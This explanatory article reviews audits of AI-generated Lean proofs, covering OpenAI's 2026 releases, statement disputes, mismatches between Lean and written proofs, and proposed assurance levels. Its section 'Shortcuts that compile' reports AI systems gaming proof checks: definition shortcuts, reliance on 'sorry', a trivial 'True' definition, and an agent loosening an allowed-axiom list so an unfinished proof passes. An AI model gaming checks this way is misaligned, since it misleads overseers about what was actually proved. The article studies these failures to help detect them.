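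The strength of the evidence depends on the version of the model. If a net has a limited number of possible states, a program can check all of them and prove, for instance, that the tank is never empty with no order on its way. Those proofs don't apply directly to a more realistic version in which the gas level and pressure vary continuously, but many simulated runs can still be used to estimate probabilities. ARIA explains this limit clearly in the post, but both versions appear as similar diagrams in the same editor. Neither the post nor the interview with HASH reports a test of whether supply-chain managers can tell a proof from an estimate.

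## What audits of AI-generated proofs have found

Mathematicians who wanted to understand the AI-generated proofs of 2026 often had to work out the explanation themselves. They did so quickly for one famous result in May, but had much more trouble with ten results that OpenAI released together in August.

### One proof in May and ten in August

In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had expected this number to grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements in which it grows distinctly faster. Kallel and El Louadi recount that on the day of the announcement, a group including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers posted a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument. The group connected its main ideas to earlier work and gave other mathematicians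 a proof they could read in the usual way. Will Sawin later supplied an explicit constant.

The August release had much stronger formal checks. Each of the ten results came with a Lean proof that has no gaps and uses only the three standard axioms. OpenAI also put the formal statements in separate files, so auditors don't have to search for them among the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The longest dispute concerned a 223-line statement, which they think the right expert could read in an afternoon.

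But there are few such experts, because the statement files contain 218 definitions of their own. The file on spherical codes has 60, and the file on the closest vector problem, which matters for some kinds of encryption, has 40. Two other files have only three each. Someone has to compare every definition with the standard meaning of the term. OpenAI's record gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so another model did the recorded check of the statements. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that a person may have read the statements without anyone recording it.

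They conclude that there are now many proofs but few people able to judge the statements. The contrast between May and August is good evidence that expert readers help, but the comparison isn't even. The mathematicians who posted on announcement day must have seen the May proof beforehand, and they had one result to explain instead of ten in different fields. OpenAI could probably have had similar success in August if it had recruited a specialist for each result.

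### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The 223-line statement concerns a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Every group has an associated algebra. Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group if the group has two properties, the infinite conjugacy class condition and property (T). OpenAI's theorem disproves this with an infinite family of different groups that have both properties and the same algebra.

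Within a day, someone published a critique claiming that the groups in the proof fail the infinite conjugacy class condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other readers found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. People then investigated the critic. The institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website, and the text looked machine-generated. Some participants asked language models which side was right. Four weeks after the release, Kallel and El Louadi could find no public record of a qualified specialist reading the statement and explaining what it meant.

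The critique is hard to reconcile with the Lean proof because, according to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. The file's other definitions are a better place to look for a mistake. For example, the definition of property (T) considers only spaces at the same Lean "universe" level as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave it to an expert to say whether this matters. A short argument suggests that it doesn't. If a larger space showed that a group lacks property (T), a smaller part of that space would show it too, and that part would fit at the group's level. An expert could check each of the other definitions in the same way.

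By September there was separate evidence that the conjecture is false. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) report in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that the mathematician Zhou, working independently of OpenAI with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, had constructed two different groups with both properties and the same algebra. The answer to Connes's question therefore no longer depends on OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI's Lean proof is still the evidence for the infinite family, which Zhou's pair doesn't reproduce.

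### Eighteen reports on ten results

Sienicki and Sienicki based their audit on 18 reports from their own review project. They found no surviving confirmed error in any of the main results. However, the reports vary in depth, and three of the results have only one report each. For example, one reviewer recalculated a central constant and got the same value, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it.

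In the most instructive mistake, a reviewer alleged in an early report on a quantum information result that a lemma had confused success with failure. The manuscript's formula gives the probability of failure, marked by a bar over a letter, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection made sense for the altered formula, and one could even have built a counterexample to it, but it didn't apply to the original. The project withdrew the objection. Log auditors run the same risk whenever a program converts records before anyone reads them.

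One reviewer of the result on Ehrhart's volume conjecture wanted minor changes, and another wanted a major revision because several steps were too compressed to check independently. Neither found an error. The Lean proof doesn't depend on how fully the manuscript explains those steps, but readers still can't verify all of the written argument.

OpenAI proved that the closest vector problem is hard even to approximate within a factor of *n*^(1/400). A mathematician named Song later proved hardness for factors up to nearly *n*^(1/8). A stronger theorem implies the weaker one if both use the same definitions, so Song's result supports OpenAI's conclusion without requiring anyone to trust the 40 definitions in OpenAI's file.

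### Four derivatives or five

In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. OpenAI also published a 166-page written proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared it with the Lean version and found places where the two differ.

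One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function *F* made up of waves in two dimensions. The lemma reverses a derivative of *F* and limits the size of the result and its first *m* derivatives. The Lean code requires limits on the size of *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*, one more than the written proof.

The difference comes from counting powers of the waves' frequency. Reversing the derivative can enlarge a wave by about one power of its frequency, and taking *m* derivatives adds *m* more. Each derivative of *F* that is under control removes one power:

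```
written proof:   1 + m - (m + 4) = -3
Lean code:       1 + m - (m + 5) = -4
```

In two dimensions, the sum over all the waves is finite if the power is below −2, so both versions work. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more about *F*, but it was strong enough for the rest of the Lean proof, and the theorem still holds. The written lemma also looks right, but anyone who applies it to a function with only *m* + 4 controlled derivatives is relying on the written argument, because Lean checked a different lemma.

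In the second mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues describe, the two versions differ more. They bound the same integral by different expressions, and the arguments for those bounds also differ. Checking such passages by hand was slow, but a model can help find mismatches. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-6 about Lemma 8.6, it identified the extra derivative in less than four minutes.

Some mathematicians now publish the Lean proof before the explanation is ready. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post written the day after OpenAI's announcement, describes Lean as a time-stamp for claiming a theorem before writing it up properly. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge, held back one result because Lean hadn't finished checking it.

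### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…* (October 2026). The Xena blog post says that about 45% of the 722 came with proof code, so roughly 400 did not. A kernel would reject a proof that relied on a wrong sign. But the Navier–Stokes case shows that the Lean version can differ from the manuscript, so the written text can contain a sign error even when it comes with proof code.

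Kallel and El Louadi complained that OpenAI's August release gave the cost per problem, under $2,000, but not how many problems the model had attempted. For the October release, Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) gives that number as about 4,000, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, ran groups of agents for a few weeks and got 45 potential papers and eight proposed experimental programmes. They estimated that reviewing them all would take more than seven months, assuming three working days for each, which is probably an underestimate. At the same rate, one person would need about nine years to review the October manuscripts.

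### Shortcuts that compile

Models sometimes write code that Lean accepts but that doesn't prove what they were asked to prove. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite two studies that counted such cases. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), reports that one research swarm passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, by Vamshi and Yang (2026), reports an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one combination of model and benchmark, because they relied on Lean's `sorry` placeholder.

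A list of the proof's axioms exposes the placeholder but not a bad definition. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "True". Every number is congruent under that definition, so Lean will accept a proof that 1 is a congruent number, although it is not. The developers had already added a check against empty files, and they kept finding new problems as they added more checks. One later file had the right definition but no theorem, and another contained half the theorem.

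A model can also move the difficult step into the theorem's assumptions, which *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) calls "hypothesis laundering". For example, the shop could prove that its software never issues an unchecked refund by assuming that every refund has been checked. It could also define "refund" as a payment that follows a check, which is an example of what the paper calls "definition drift".

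Some faults of this kind look accidental. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes a month-long project in kinetic theory, the study of large numbers of moving particles. A mathematician directed an AI system that wrote all the Lean code. One definition required an equation to hold for every function in a test class, but the class mistakenly contained only the function that is zero everywhere. For that function the equation becomes 0 = 0, so anything satisfied the definition and a key statement was trivially true. The code compiled without errors, and a person noticed the fault while reading it.

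In a related project, *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), the agent and the mathematician worked for ten days without noticing that a symbol they took to mean "smooth" has a stricter meaning in Mathlib. Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain the library, noticed the error as soon as they announced the result. Correcting it made the theorem stronger, because the theorem then assumed less. He also suggested proving that at least one example satisfies all 12 of the theorem's conditions, which would show that the theorem isn't true only because nothing meets them.

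Failure to prove a formal statement can be a sign that the statement is false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), the AI system missed three false statements in several rounds of its own checks. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement whenever a gap persists. A trivially true statement gives no such warning because it is easy to prove.

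An agent can also tamper with the checks. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), an agent once loosened a list of permitted axioms so that its unfinished proof would pass. Another check exposed the change 14 minutes later.

Agents can cause faults, but they can also find them. In *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the researchers had GPT-6 Astra try to break their own Lean code for several hours, either by proving a statement they believed was out of reach or by finding a counterexample to a published result they relied on. It didn't prove the statement, but it found wrong claims in two of the sources. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, agents found a fault in the project's own certificate checker. The agents had first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimization models. After they repaired the checker,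 a new run certified 203. None of the earlier bounds turned out to be false, but some of the certificates had not justified them.

### How AI-written Lean code differs

An AI-written proof can be valid and still be hard to reuse or learn from. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) reports an expert review of one such proof. Its overall structure followed the expected outline, which the reviewers considered remarkable for a system that had only the theorem and a textbook proof. The definitions were worse because the agent had written them for this particular proof, and most of the intermediate results were too narrow for anyone else to use.

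In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) looked for such differences across whole libraries. They counted intermediate claims, which are facts proved inside a longer proof that no other proof can use, and items marked "private", which no other file can use. They class a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it.

| Library | Written by | Intermediate claims per theorem | Items marked private |
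|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs | People | 0.89 | 3.3% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 37.1% |

People wrote the archive's proofs to establish single results, and it has as many intermediate claims as two of the AI-written libraries. The code's purpose may therefore explain part of the difference in intermediate claims. But the archive has few private items, so purpose doesn't explain why AI systems mark so much code private.

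*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examines the proofs as Lean's kernel receives them, in 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of 524. Among other things, Aryal measured how well the proofs avoid repetition. Suppose a ten-line argument is needed four times. Writing it out each time takes 40 lines, but proving it once and citing it four times takes about 14. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of the possible savings, compared with 73% for Mathlib's. Among proofs that don't use Lean's automatic search commands, the figures are 55% and 86%. Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

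Some of his first impressions were wrong. OpenAI's proofs are longer mainly because they use more automatic search. Their text also looked very different from Mathlib's, but about three quarters of the difference came from the names of lemmas and other items. Neither study asked people to read the proofs, so the measurements can't show how much harder the AI-written ones are to understand.

### Turning a Lean file into a paper

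Some companies have people write the paper after the machine has finished. In *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) gave a system called AxiomProver a number theory conjecture written in ordinary language. It returned a formal statement and a complete proof of about 3,500 lines, more than 1,000 of which prove part of a classical theorem that the paper only cites.

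To write the paper, the human authors had to work through the Lean code, reconstruct the ideas and decide what to leave out, which they say was "not a matter of reformatting". Lean code includes every routine step and often takes whichever route suits the library, even when another would be easier to understand. The paper explains the proof better, but its argument is new and Lean hasn't checked it line by line. In August, OpenAI wrote the argument first and the Lean code afterwards, and still had to make the two match.

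Biswal, Ono and Zhang (2026), in *Chebyshev Quotients, Demazure Multiplicities, and Dyck-Path Models*, used the same system, AxiomProver, and describe the same difficulty. Their abstract says that AxiomProver "autonomously produced" the theorems, which a reader could seriously misread as meaning that it thought of them. A short note in the appendix explains that the authors wrote the statements and the system formalised and proved them.

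### Remedies

Kallel and El Louadi praise OpenAI for separating statements from proofs and recommend that developers also use library definitions wherever they exist. This could make the statement files longer, but readers would see fewer unfamiliar terms. The recommendation won't help where the library has no suitable definition.

They want developers to disclose how many problems they attempted and abandoned, what the failures cost, how long people spent on the statements, and who reviewed them with what qualifications. They also suggest four levels of assurance:

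1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The statements are also in separate files, ready for an audit.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. Someone has also explained in print why the formal statement matches the informal one.

They place the August release at the second level and, in effect, the May result at the fourth. Readers would learn more from these levels than from the word "verified". The third level requires a named person whom a journal can credit and readers can ask about the work.

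Assigning a single level to a whole paper can hide differences between its parts. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that labels each item in a paper separately. An item may be missing from the Lean code, planned, stated without a proof, partly matched or fully formalised. The Navier–Stokes lemma would probably count as partly matched, even though the main theorem is complete. LeanTrail uses a language model to compare the statements, so its labels can be wrong, but an expert can use them to decide where to look first. *ProofVMM* (2026) proposes a five-tier scale for auditing Lean projects and lists similar tools.

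STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests authors by requiring a video for every submission in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are also public, and nobody may submit more than five. Even with these rules, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

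A video can show that at least one person understands the argument well enough to present it. It's weaker evidence that a formal statement is right, because an author can explain a theorem clearly without having read the Lean code. The rule also doesn't apply to results that companies publish on their own websites.

### Software, compliance and the choice of cases

Kallel and El Louadi think the lesson applies exactly to software specifications. In some ways a company is worse off. A famous conjecture has a published wording that experts have discussed for decades, while the shop's refund rule may exist only in a handbook that two managers read differently. No library contains a well-tested definition of "identity check", and the shop's rule may change next month.

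In other ways the company's task is easier. Judging the Connes statement takes someone who knows both operator algebras and Lean, but a shop manager can say at once whether Ben should have received his money. Engineers can also test the software by running it, which isn't possible with a theorem about infinite groups. Compliance work relies less on complete formal proofs, and Kallel and El Louadi advise against adding them everywhere. They ask only that nobody report a passed mechanical check as if it settled what a rule means.

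None of these cases shows how often AI-generated proofs have faulty statements. Kallel and El Louadi chose two releases from one company because they were well documented. The figures of 34 of 71 and 19 of 44 come from particular experimental systems, and published proofs may have passed stricter checks. Accounts of single projects include only the faults that someone caught.

Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest a better method, in which experts check a random sample and publish the error rate. This method would suit the October release. If specialists checked a random 30 of its Lean statements and found them all faithful, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the release's Lean statements were unfaithful. At an afternoon per statement, the check would take about 15 working days, though it would need experts from many fields.
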